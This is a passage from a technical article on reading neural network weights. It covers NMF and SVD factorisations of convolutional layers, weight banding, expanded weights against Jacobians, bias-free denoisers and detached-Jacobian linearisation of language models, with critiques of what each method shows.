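| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | 0 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| Fine on both sides | 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Smooth on both sides | 0 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

Uniform texture cancels out, however strong it is, and the ReLU removes the response to the reverse arrangement. Rotating the two spatial patterns gives a detector for another orientation without changing the factors.

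### How much of the result comes from the method

The number of factors also depends partly on whether the method allows negative amounts of a channel. In the simplified detector, the weights on F and S are (1,−1) on the left and (−1,1) on the right. One row is the negative of the other, so SVD would need only one direction, fine minus smooth. One-sided NMF cannot use a negative amount of a channel, so it needs two factors. Since the spatial patterns in the real network are almost exact opposites, an SVD of the same matrix would probably capture most of both factors in one direction.

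One-sided NMF could also have returned mixtures of fine and smooth, as it could mix windows and wheels in the earlier example. The researchers mention that they treated positive and negative influences separately, which may have removed this ambiguity. If excitation and inhibition go into separate rows, the rows become (1,0) and (0,1), which only the pure parts can reproduce. The evidence for the two groups of channels also includes the clusters visible in the weights before NMF and the tuning curves that tested the factors afterwards.

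*High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that the bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a, which reduces the number of channels before the 3×3 convolution, closely resembles the factorisation. The architecture may therefore partly explain why the two factors look so clean. But the bottleneck has many more than two channels, so it could not by itself have forced the weights into two groups.

Results from other networks help answer this objection. The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through. They then factored the weights of the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet, and obtained one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor each time. They report similar factors in networks without this bottleneck. They also found a few candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places.

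Two factors do not capture every detail. Unit 181 of conv2d2 already detects contrasts of texture and has its own spatial structure, so it could have served as one of the smaller detectors in the alternative design. In that case, its weights to unit 70 of mixed3a should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, it contributes as part of the high-frequency factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias everywhere. The high-frequency factor also responds weakly to bright green and magenta, which might explain why those colours appear on the high-frequency side of the optimised images.

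The article did not replace the detectors' weights with their two-factor approximation to see whether they still worked. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a companion article on the same network, came closer to such a test. Researchers worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, then used the same ideas to write a small network's weights by hand. The handmade detectors responded to artificial curves approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. A successful reconstruction shows that an explanation is enough to produce the behaviour, which neither an optimised image nor a tuning curve can establish.

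### Limits of factoring unit by unit

This method suits high-low frequency detectors unusually well because they all share two simple factors. *Visualizing Weights* gives the detectors that distinguish black and white from colour as another example of a family with few factors. For other units, a factor can be polysemantic. For example, an object boundary detector usually responds to a change from fine to smooth in either direction, so the basic factorisation puts high-low frequency detectors of both directions into the same factor, which makes that factor hard to analyse.

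Factoring each unit separately also has the drawback that every unit gets its own factors, so a "red" group of channels for one unit may have little in common with a red group for its neighbour. The researchers avoided this problem for the six high-low frequency detectors by factoring them together, but someone first had to recognise that they belonged together.

### Weight banding

The three-colour display led to one discovery that did not require knowing what any factor meant. The last convolutional layers of several image networks consist almost entirely of horizontal stripes when drawn this way. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) recount in *Weight Banding* that one of them found the pattern by accident and took it for a bug. No single weight is unusual, and the uniformity appears only when one sees the filters of many units side by side.

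To make this comparison, the researchers reduced the input channels of each unit to three factors. Any factor could be shown as red, green or blue, so they used a rule of thumb to keep the colours consistent across units. InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 all had stripes in their last convolutional layer, but AlexNet did not.

A horizontal stripe means that a filter's weights change from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right. Petrov and colleagues linked these stripes to global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions at the end of many networks. The average retains how strongly a feature occurred but not where. The researchers hypothesised that the last filters compensate by recording relative vertical position before averaging removes it. If a filter detects one feature above another, its response still carries some of this information after averaging.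 AlexNet has no global average pooling. Its next layer has separate weights for every position, and these weights vary strongly with height in the image.

They tested the idea by training a simplified network with six groups of convolutions and global average pooling at the end, which reliably produced stripes. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Result in the last convolutional layer |
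|---|---|
| Rotate all training images by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes |
| Remove global average pooling | No stripes |
| Average only along each row | Stripes seem to disappear, but appear in the layer before |

The rotation makes it unlikely that NMF or a numerical fault created the stripes, since either should have left them horizontal. The stripes depend on the images, presumably because photographs have a consistent top and bottom. Removing the pooling is a less controlled experiment, because it gave the next layer 49 times as many weights and the network overfitted its training images. Averaging along rows produced stripes one layer earlier, which surprised the researchers. This version preserves vertical position, so the hypothesis doesn't obviously explain those stripes.

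They also retrained three standard networks, InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, with the same changes. Rotation turned the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation. Even so, the researchers tested their hypothesis by changing the supposed cause of the pattern, a test that most interpretations of weight factors lack.

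### Singular vectors of a convolutional layer

Applying NMF to a few units requires someone to choose them. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), Praggastis, Brown and colleagues factored whole layers instead. They hoped to find a network's most important features without deciding in advance which human concepts to look for.

SVD needs a matrix, but the weights of a convolutional layer form an array with four axes. Suppose that the layer has d filters, each with c input channels and k×k positions. Praggastis and colleagues flatten each filter into one row, which gives a matrix W̄ of size d × ck². They flatten the input in a corresponding way. Each k×k patch of the input, with all its channels, becomes a column of a matrix Ψ(X). Such a patch is called a receptive field. If the output has n×n positions, there are n² columns, and

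W̄ Ψ(X) = Ȳ

where each row of Ȳ is one output channel, flattened. Their smallest example is the first layer of a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28×28 pixels. The layer has 32 filters of 3×3 pixels with one input channel, so W̄ is 32 by 9. Each digit contains 26×26 = 676 patches, so Ψ(X) is 9 by 676. The SVD gives at most nine input directions, and each one is a 3×3 pattern.

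The alternative, called the Toeplitz form, is to flatten the whole input into one vector and repeat every filter once for each place where the layer applies it, with zeros elsewhere. It produces the same output from a much larger matrix, with dn² rows and cm² columns for an input of m×m positions. For the small MNIST layer, the matrix would be 21,632 by 784. In the second layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 weight layers, W̄ has 64 singular values and the Toeplitz form has about 3.2 million.

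Praggastis and colleagues prefer W̄ for two main reasons. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, and W̄ stores them once, leaving the repetition to Ψ(X). The product W̄W̄ᵀ is also easy to interpret because each entry measures how similar two filters are. The corresponding product for the Toeplitz form contains n² copies of these entries, along with comparisons between filters at different positions that they found hard to interpret. However, the singular values of the Toeplitz form give exactly how much the layer can amplify a whole input, which those of W̄ do not.

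Their empirical argument builds on earlier work by Martin and Mahoney on fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. In well-trained networks, the squared singular values of such layers tend to have a heavy-tailed distribution that roughly follows a power law, with a few values far larger than the rest. Martin and Mahoney combined the exponents of these power laws with the largest squared singular values into a score that helps to predict a network's accuracy without test data. Praggastis and colleagues computed this score for convolutional layers in three families of networks, and it predicted accuracy considerably better when computed from W̄ than from the Toeplitz form.

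The support from individual layers is more mixed. In the first layer of VGG-16, W̄ has a heavy tail and the Toeplitz form does not. A smaller exponent indicates a heavier tail, and W̄ has the smaller exponent in layers 2 to 6, for instance 1.66 against 4.63 in layer 2. In layers 7 to 13 the Toeplitz form has the smaller exponent, with 1.75 against 4.02 in layer 13. A spectrum that predicts accuracy shows that the singular values reflect something about training, but not that a person could make sense of the singular vectors.

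### Images for singular vectors

To see what a singular vector responds to, Praggastis and colleagues optimise an image for it. Let vᵢ be an input direction, uᵢ the matching output direction and sᵢ the singular value. They call sᵢ(vᵢ · p) the signal of a receptive field p along vᵢ, and look for the image that maximises the total signal over all positions:

maximise Σⱼ sᵢ vᵢᵀΨ(X)ⱼ = Σⱼ uᵢᵀW̄ Ψ(X)ⱼ

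Here X is the layer's input when the network receives the image, and Ψ(X)ⱼ is the jth receptive field of X. The two sides are equal because uᵢᵀW̄ = sᵢvᵢᵀ. The factor sᵢ does not affect which image is best for a single vector, but it matters when one image is optimised for several vectors at once. The researchers also apply the small random transformations that keep noise out of feature visualisations.

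They warn that summing the signal over positions can spread it across the image. Suppose one image has a signal of 1 at each of 100 positions and another has a signal of 100 at one position and 0 elsewhere. Both score 100, although real photographs may contain the feature in only one place. The optimised image can then show a diffuse texture for a direction that responds to a compact object.

As a check, they look for images in the training or test set that produce the largest total signal. These images contain only patterns that occur in the data. But the selection uses the same sum, so it too can favour a weak response to a texture that covers the photograph over a strong response in one spot. For early layers they add heat maps, which show the signal at each position instead of summing it.

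To decide which vectors to examine, the researchers averaged each vector's signal over each image. They called a vector significant for a class if this average passed a high threshold on most images of that class, usually 75 per cent. They then grouped vectors that were significant for the same classes. A vector shared by many classes should represent a general feature, while one significant for only one class should help distinguish that class from the others. They drew these relations as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points.

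This procedure considers only positive signals, which they found the most informative. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so an equally valid run of the same program could flip the vector and make it significant for different classes. Considering both positive and negative signals would avoid this.

On MNIST they studied a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using 50 test images of each digit. Ten singular vectors of the second convolutional layer passed the test. They fell into four groups, one of which was significant for every digit. Vector 14 responded to large black regions. Vector 7 did too, but more strongly where the black lay just left of a white stroke. Vector 15 responded most to white areas with narrow bands of black around the edges. The researchers concluded that this part of the layer appears to separate images partly by how much of them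 is background. In the first fully connected layer, the two largest singular values corresponded to recognisable shapes, an S-curve and a figure of eight.

The results for VGG-16 rely more on visual impressions. In a version trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, optimised images connected with animals had softer edges than those connected with vehicles. For a version trained on ImageNet, the paper shows an optimised image for a singular vector that was significant for two photographs of dogs. It also highlights the parts of the photographs whose activations most resemble those of the optimised image. The researchers found the optimised images from the ImageNet version sharper and easier to interpret. They released their software and an online gallery covering the layers of VGG-16, so readers can see more than the few published examples.

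The paper's theory emphasises the vectors with the largest singular values because the layer amplifies these directions most. It cites work by Dittmer, King and Maass indicating that only inputs well aligned with such directions survive the ReLU. Yet Brown, a co-author, later wrote in an online comment that the top direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. In the ImageNet version of VGG-16, it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. He said that the directions were "at times more interpretable" than single units, and wondered how useful the method would be for less linear layers.

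A singular vector with a larger singular value also does not necessarily contribute more to the network's output, as *SpecXAI* (2023) notes in its study of AlexNet and VGG-11. A direction present in almost every photograph can carry a strong signal but do little to separate one class from another.

### What a factor means in each method

The factors from NMF and SVD differ in more than whether they can contain negative values, because the two lines of work arranged the weights differently before factoring them. The NMF matrix for the high-low frequency detectors had a column for each input channel and a row for each combination of detector and position, so each factor was a group of channels without positions. In W̄, each column is a channel at a particular position, so a singular vector is a complete spatial pattern.

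Take the simplified detector from before and add its mirror image. With the columns in the order fine left, fine right, smooth left, smooth right, W̄ is

| Detector | Weights |
|---|---|
| Fine on the left | (1,−1,−1,1) |
| Fine on the right | (−1,1,1,−1) |

The only non-zero singular value is √8, with the input direction ½(1,−1,−1,1). An image optimised for this direction would have fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right, and one optimised for its negative would have the reverse. SVD has recovered the axis along which the two detectors differ, but without the useful separation of fine and smooth textures that NMF gave.

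Detectors at many orientations would make the SVD harder to interpret. Suppose each detector's weights are a mixture of a left-right pattern and an equally strong up-down pattern, and the orientations are evenly spaced around the circle. The two singular values are then equal, and SVD can return any perpendicular pair of orientations in that plane. The orientation in the optimised image would therefore be arbitrary and would not be evidence about the network. NMF over channels would still return the fine and smooth factors, whatever the angles.

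SVD has the advantage of giving one set of directions for the whole layer, so the factors don't differ from unit to unit and nobody has to pick out a family beforehand. One can also use SVD with the other arrangement. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), a study of a maze-solving network, describes reshaping an array with width, height and channels into a matrix of channels by positions. Each term of the matrix's SVD then pairs a channel direction with a spatial pattern.

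The evidence for the high-low frequency factors includes the raw weights, the tuning curves and the presence of the same factors in several networks, as well as the pictures. Praggastis and colleagues used example photographs, heat maps and associations with classes, but they did not vary a feature systematically or remove a singular vector to see the effect on the network. They also did not compare the singular vectors of the same network trained from different starting weights, which matters because Sule and colleagues found that explanations from SVD can depend on those weights.

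### Later tests

Most later work has tested whether high-low frequency contrast is a real feature rather than whether the weight factors are correct. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for it in ResNet-18, another image classifier. Two of them had also worked on the SVD paper. They collected the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden layer, to tell these photographs from random ones.

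The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where the original units also occur. To rule out that the probes merely detected boundaries, the researchers trained others to separate the high-low photographs from photographs that activated boundary and curve detectors. These probes were right about 75 to 90 per cent of the time. The concept was still present after the researchers removed the 10,000 training images that had contributed most to it and retrained the network.

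The study supports the idea that different networks represent this contrast. But each validation set contained only 20 photographs, so a single photograph changed the accuracy by five percentage points. The labels also came from InceptionV1's units. A probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not how the weights of earlier layers produced it.

More surprising support comes from neuroscience. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues trained a network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to images. They used it to generate varied images that should excite a given neuron, and confirmed the predictions in living mice. Many neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part responded to a high-frequency texture even when it shifted, and the other responded only to a fixed low-frequency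 pattern.

An earlier version of the work, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), reports that 76.5 per cent of the neurons preferred a higher frequency in the shifting part than in the fixed part, and 5.3 per cent the reverse. It also notes that the neurons resemble units in artificial networks. The match is incomplete, since both factors in InceptionV1 respond to a general type of texture, while the low-frequency part of these neurons needs a specific pattern. Still, the resemblance makes it less likely that the detectors are a quirk of one architecture.

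Research on InceptionV1 has moved towards directions learned from activations. Gorton (2024) found missing curve detectors using sparse autoencoders trained on the first five layers, including conv2d1, conv2d2 and mixed3a. These autoencoders could be used to check whether any direction learned from activations matches the high-frequency or low-frequency factor found in the weights. A more direct test, which none of these later studies ran, would replace the weights of the six detectors with their two-factor approximation and measure how the responses change.

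## Linearising several layers into one matrix

A weight matrix describes one step of a network. Relating units that lie several steps apart requires a single matrix for everything in between, but because of the ReLUs, no matrix can do this exactly for every input. There are two common approximations. Expanded weights are the product of the weight matrices, ignoring the nonlinear steps, so they don't depend on the input. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and it describes the network at one input. Researchers can factor and visualise either matrix like ordinary weights.

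### How the two matrices differ

Take a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

For a given x, call a hidden unit active if the ReLU lets its value through. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Then

Jacobian at x = W₂DW₁

expanded weights = W₂W₁

Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum over all the paths from one input to one output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The same entry of the Jacobian includes only the paths through active units. The two entries agree when every hidden unit on those paths is active, or when the contributions of the inactive paths happen to sum to zero. In a deeper network, each ReLU layer has its own matrix D, and a path counts towards the Jacobian only if all the units along it are active.

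Averaging the Jacobian of this small network over many inputs gives W₂PW₁, where the diagonal of P holds the fraction of inputs on which each hidden unit is active. Expanded weights replace all these fractions with 1, so they overstate the influence of units that are rarely active.

Automatic differentiation computes both matrices. A program runs the network on an input, stores the intermediate values, then works backwards from one output unit, multiplying by the derivative of each step. One backward pass gives the derivative of that unit with respect to every input, which is one row of the Jacobian. For expanded weights, *Visualizing Weights* describes doing the same calculation after removing each nonlinear step or replacing it with the closest linear one. The altered network has the same gradient at every input, so even a blank image will do. The researchers also liked this approach because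 it works without knowing how the software stores the weights.

In a convolutional network, the row for one output unit consists of a grid for each input channel, just like ordinary weights. The grids grow with every layer, so a 3×3 convolution followed by a 5×5 convolution gives 7×7 grids.

Expanded weights also remove one ambiguity in factoring. Rescaling a hidden unit changes W₁, W₂ and their factors but not the product W₂W₁, so expanded weights don't depend on the arbitrary scales of the units they skip. They still depend on the scales of the units at either end.

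### Looking two layers back

Multiplying the weights of several layers together can reveal a simpler structure than the weights of one layer do. For example, unit 208 of layer mixed3b in InceptionV1 detects black and white in the centre of its field of view. The five units in the previous layer, mixed3a, with the strongest weights to it distinguish black and white from colour. These weights show which units it combines, but not what those units detect together.

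Voss and colleagues therefore computed the expanded weights from conv2d2, two layers back, and used a factorisation to arrange the eighteen strongest in two rows. Together, these weights detect an absence of colour in the centre. This pattern can arise when many paths have the same sign. Suppose a colour channel has a weight of −0.5 to a black-and-white detector, which has a weight of 0.8 to unit 208. This path contributes −0.4, and similar paths through the other detectors add to it.

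The expanded weights are only approximate because they ignore the ReLU. Once enough colour has reduced a black-and-white detector's output to zero, more colour cannot reduce it further, but the expanded weight treats the inhibition as if it kept increasing. The evidence for this reading of unit 208 is a diagram of its weights. Measuring the unit's response as colour in the centre increases would show where the linear description stops being accurate.

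The most common use of expanded weights is to skip bottleneck layers, whose few channels are often polysemantic, and connect a unit to the wider layer before them. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b goes from 256 channels through 32 to 96, so its expanded weights have 5×5×256×96 = 614,400 entries, about seven times as many as the two stored arrays combined. But each entry links two channels that are more likely to be interpretable than the bottleneck channels.

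Because everything passes through the 32-channel bottleneck, a matrix of the expanded weights with one column for each of the 256 input channels still has at most 32 non-zero singular values. Finding that 32 directions explain all the variance would therefore reflect only the architecture.

Weights expanded across several layers often form smooth spatial shapes, which Voss and colleagues compare to electron orbitals. They show this for the weights from conv2d1 to unit 268 of mixed3b and state that such smoothness is typical. They did not know how to interpret it but thought it suggested rich spatial structure on the scale of several layers. Some of the smoothness may come from the multiplication itself, since each further convolution spreads a weight over neighbouring positions. Repeating the calculation on an untrained network would show how much of the smoothness arises this way.

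InceptionV1's expanded weights can't be checked against a known correct answer. Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network*, made such a check possible for small networks by training them on data whose hidden causes they had chosen. They eventually wanted to learn how mutations affect gene activity through unmeasured steps in the cell. They drew a graph with 16 inputs, 16 outputs and two layers of hidden causes, generated 5,000 examples from it, and trained the networks to predict the outputs. They then multiplied the weight matrices from each unit to the outputs, ignoring the nonlinear steps. This gave 16 numbers for each unit, which they drew as a 4×4 picture. They had designed the graph so that each cause would produce a recognisable pattern, such as a plus sign or a small square.

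In one ordinary network, trained on data without noise, the pictures matched all the input patterns and six of the seven hidden ones, with no false patterns. In another, trained on noisy data, they matched all the input patterns but only four of the hidden ones, and included three false patterns. Both networks were trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Young and colleagues say that without this penalty, most of the pictures of hidden units would look like static. So multiplying the weights together can recover real structure even though it leaves out the nonlinearities, at least in a small network where training has removed most of the competing paths.

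### When excitation and inhibition cancel

A very small network shows how expanded weights can fail completely. Consider

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

There are two paths from x to y, one with weights 1 and 1 and the other with weights −1 and 1. The value of x determines y completely, with a slope of +1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. But the paths contribute 1 and −1 to the expanded weight, so it is zero, as it would be if x had no effect on y.

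Changing one sign produces the opposite error:

| Function | Expanded weight | Slope for positive x | Slope for negative x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The function in the second row is y = x. Its expanded weight is twice the true slope at every input because it adds the contributions of both hidden units, which are never active together.

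The first kind of error occurs in InceptionV1. Unit 345 of mixed3b is a boundary detector that takes some of its input from high-low frequency detectors of both directions in mixed3a. Unit 89 of conv2d2, a high-frequency unit, strongly affects these detectors. It excites a detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and does the reverse for the detector's mirror image. These effects cancel out in the expanded weights from unit 89 to unit 345, so the boundary detector appears unaffected by high frequencies two layers back, although they both excite and inhibit it, depending on the context.

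The connection with |x| is exact for the simplified detector of the previous section. Let d = F(left) − F(right) + S(right) − S(left), where F measures fine texture and S smooth texture. One detector computes ReLU(d), its mirror image computes ReLU(−d), and a boundary detector that adds them computes |d|. The boundary detector's four expanded weights are all zero.

The cancellation hides the boundary detector's input altogether. Factoring the weights from mixed3a, one layer back, avoids this because detectors of both directions excite the boundary detector. But they then share one component, as the previous section described, so the component shows the input without separating the two directions.

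### Three ways to recover the separate cases

Voss and colleagues name three more sophisticated techniques for such cases, and left the discussion of them to a future article.

The largest attainable gradient between two units measures how strongly one can excite the other. For y = |x| it is 1, so x can excite y. In a real network, finding this gradient requires a search over inputs. Adding up only the positive paths gives an upper limit without a search, but the gradient may never reach it. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both paths are positive and their sum is 2, but the slope never exceeds 1.

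One can also take the gradient at a particular example. The slope of |x| is 1 at x = 3 and −1 at x = −3. Each slope is correct at its own example, but the reader has to choose the examples, and a poor choice can miss a case.

Factoring the gradients over many examples would find the main cases automatically. Each example gives one row of a table. For the simplified boundary detector, with the columns in the order F(left), F(right), S(left), S(right), the rows are

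| Image | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Fine on the left, smooth on the right | (1,−1,−1,1) |
| Smooth on the left, fine on the right | (−1,1,1,−1) |

If both kinds of image are equally common, the average gradient is zero, just like the expanded weights. SVD of the table returns a single direction, with positive amounts for one kind of image and negative amounts for the other. If the positive and negative parts of each row are separated first, NMF returns two factors, one for each kind of image. The result depends on the images in the table as well as on the weights.

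### When the Jacobian reproduces the output

The Jacobian describes how the output changes near an input, which is usually not enough to calculate the output. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, the slope is 1, so slope times input is 3, but the output is 2. The difference comes from the constant −1, called a bias.

In a ReLU network without biases the difference disappears. At any input x, each ReLU layer multiplies its values by a matrix D of zeros and ones, so

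f(x) = W_L D_{L−1} … D₁W₁x = J(x)x

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. The equation holds because small changes in x do not switch any unit on or off, except at the exact points where a unit's input is zero, and the matrices D therefore behave as constants when one takes the derivative. For |x|, this gives 1 × 3 = 3 at x = 3 and (−1) × (−3) = 3 at x = −3.

*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Kadkhodaie et al., 2019) proves that multiplying the input of such a network by a non-negative number α multiplies its output by α. Scaling by a positive number does not change the sign of any unit's input, so the same units stay active. Differentiating f(αx) = αf(x) with respect to α and setting α to 1 gives J(x)x = f(x) again. This derivation applies to any smooth function with the scaling property, with or without ReLUs, so it will matter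 for transformers.

Mohan and colleagues removed the biases to make denoisers, networks that estimate a clean photograph from one with random noise, work at noise levels outside their training range. Ordinary denoisers worked poorly at those levels, and the researchers found that the combined effect of the biases grew explosively there. Bias-free versions of four architectures kept working. One, trained only on noise with a standard deviation σ of up to 10 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, could still denoise a photograph at σ = 90. Newer designs also omit biases, including the one in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026).

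### Singular vectors that are already images

A denoiser's input and output are both images, so one can interpret its Jacobian without feature visualisation. Each row of the Jacobian holds the weights that the network applies to the noisy pixels to estimate one clean pixel, and one can display the row as an image. Mohan and colleagues found that these weights compute a local average. The average covers a wide area in smooth regions, stays on one side of a nearby edge, and spreads further as noise increases.

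They also applied SVD to the 1,600 × 1,600 Jacobians for ten noisy photographs (40×40 pixels, σ = 50). Most singular values sᵢ were close to zero. For the others, the input direction vᵢ and the output direction uᵢ were nearly the same, so the network responds to a pattern in the noisy image and returns roughly the same pattern. These patterns showed features of the clean photograph, while those with singular values near zero were unstructured. The network therefore behaves approximately like a projection that keeps the part of the image in a small set of directions and discards the rest.

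To count the directions, Mohan and colleagues used the sum of the squared singular values:

d = s₁² + s₂² + …

If the network kept exactly 50 directions, 50 singular values would be 1 and the rest 0, and d would be 50. In general, d measures how much random noise gets through. On average, d fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, so the network kept fewer directions when there was more noise. The kept directions contained almost all of the clean image at every noise level from 10 to 100. The set kept at low noise also contained more than 95 per cent of the directions kept at higher noise.

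The count also explains how the error grows with σ. The remaining noise has a total variance of about σ²d, so if d is proportional to 1/σ, the squared error is proportional to σ. A projection onto a fixed set of directions would have an error proportional to σ². The networks' measured performance followed the σ scaling, which is good evidence that the low-dimensional description captures how they work.

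Individual singular vectors need more cautious interpretation. In an exact projection, all the non-zero singular values equal 1, so SVD may return any set of perpendicular directions that spans the same space. The closer a denoiser comes to a projection, the less the shape of any one vector matters compared with the space they span together. The vectors also depend on both the photograph and the network. Mohan and colleagues called their interpretations "very local" because small changes in the image switch units on or off, which changes the matrix.

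### Freezing parts of a transformer

For some operations in a transformer, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not give the output, even without biases. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector called an embedding, and repeatedly updates these vectors to predict the next token. One such operation is normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its size. Normalising x and 2x gives the same result, so the derivative in the direction of x is zero, and multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by x gives zero instead of the normalised vector.

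Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, avoids this by writing each operation as A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. He runs the model on a text and then holds every A(x) at the value it had on that text. During differentiation the program treats these values as constants, a step that programmers call detaching. The operations become:

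| Operation | Held constant | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The size by which the model divides | The vector |
| Attention, which mixes information from several tokens | How much each token contributes to the mixture | The information that the tokens contribute |
| Swish, x · sigmoid(βx) | The sigmoid | x |

For Swish with β = 1 at x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, and multiplying it by x gives 2.182, which doesn't match the output. If the sigmoid is held constant, the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by x gives the output exactly.

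Applied to the whole model, the method gives one matrix for each token of the text. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian, then

y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ

where y is the vector from which the model calculates a score for every possible next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, a language model from Meta, an embedding has 3,072 entries, so each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. Computing the matrices for eight tokens took about ten seconds.

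Golden tested the equation on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. With 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ with 16-bit arithmetic, as expected if the remaining error is mostly rounding. The reconstruction from the ordinary Jacobian was far from the output.

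### Words for the singular vectors

Golden translates the singular vectors into tokens, because embeddings can't be viewed as images. For each input direction, he finds the tokens with the most similar embeddings. For each output direction, he uses the matrix that the model applies to its final vector to score possible next tokens. His main example is the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". The leading output directions gave candidates for the next word, including "most" and "first". The input directions gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the text. The two directions in each pair differ considerably, unlike in a denoiser, because the input direction relates to what the model has read and the output direction to what may come next.

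He also applied the method to intermediate layers. In Qwen 3 14B, the singular vectors of early layers gave unintelligible tokens. By layer 25, words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" appeared, and the predicted word "only" became prominent in later layers. For 38 of 100 short phrases, Qwen's second and third directions contained relevant words in other languages. For "The broken", they included the Chinese words for "bicycle", "vase", "necklace" and "window".

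Golden measured dimensionality with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For the first token of the 100 phrases, the stable rank averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means the other squared singular values add up to 1 per cent of the largest squared value. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation.

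The contribution of each pair of singular vectors to the output y depends on both its singular value and how well the input lines up with vᵢ, so a low stable rank does not guarantee that the first few pairs approximate y well. For example, a matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 101/100 = 1.01. If the input lies along the second direction, the output comes entirely from the smaller singular value, and an approximation that kept only the larger one would return zero. Rebuilding y from the first few terms and measuring the error tests the approximation directly.

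### Many matrices give the same output

The tiny reconstruction error is also weaker evidence than it seems. It confirms that the algebra and the program are right, but many matrices send the same x to the same y. For a single token, the matrix

yxᵀ / (xᵀx)

does so exactly. It has a stable rank of 1 and its output direction decodes to the model's prediction, yet it contains nothing about how the model arrived at y. A bias-free ReLU network does not have this freedom, because its Jacobian has to give the correct output for all the inputs in a small region around x.

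Golden's matrices contain more than this trivial one because he builds them from the model's own operations, but the result depends on what he holds constant. Suppose a unit multiplies two dot products with the input, (w · x)(z · x). Holding the first constant gives a matrix that responds to the direction z, and holding the second constant gives one that responds to w. Both matrices reproduce the output, but they would decode to different words. Llama's SwiGLU layers multiply two dot products in much this way, and Golden holds constant the one that passes through Swish. Similarly, holding the attention mixture constant leaves out a token's influence on which other tokens the model attends to, which may be the token's most important effect in some texts.

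Golden offers different evidence from a pilot experiment with three models. He computed the matrix of an intermediate layer for the text "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge", and applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated text. He then mixed the result into that layer's normal activations. With this change, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Without it, the model described two people near a building. Golden takes this as validation that the matrix captures meaning. The result shows that the output directions affect the model's output. However, a matrix dominated by one output direction maps almost any input onto that direction, so adding a fixed "bridge" vector might have had the same effect. Comparing the two would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

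### What a matrix for one input leaves out

In a ReLU network, the Jacobian stays the same across a small region of inputs and changes only when a unit switches on or off. Each of Golden's matrices holds only at a single point, and he notes that the matrix becomes extremely different a short distance away. He considers this less serious for language models, since their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and never points in between. This is a fair reply to the objection about nearby points, but replacing one token with another is a much larger step than the distances over which the matrix changes, and the matrix has to be computed again for each new text.

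Linearising a model for one text therefore loses the main attraction of reading weights, the prospect of a description that does not depend on context. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* aims for such a description and treats weights as the natural starting point, because they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. A matrix for one text can explain at most one prediction. It cannot show what the model would do if a word changed, or whether the same mechanism operates in another text. Golden suggests computing the matrices for many predictions and looking for patterns among them, which resembles Voss and colleagues' proposal to factor gradients over many examples.

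### Averaging Jacobians over many texts

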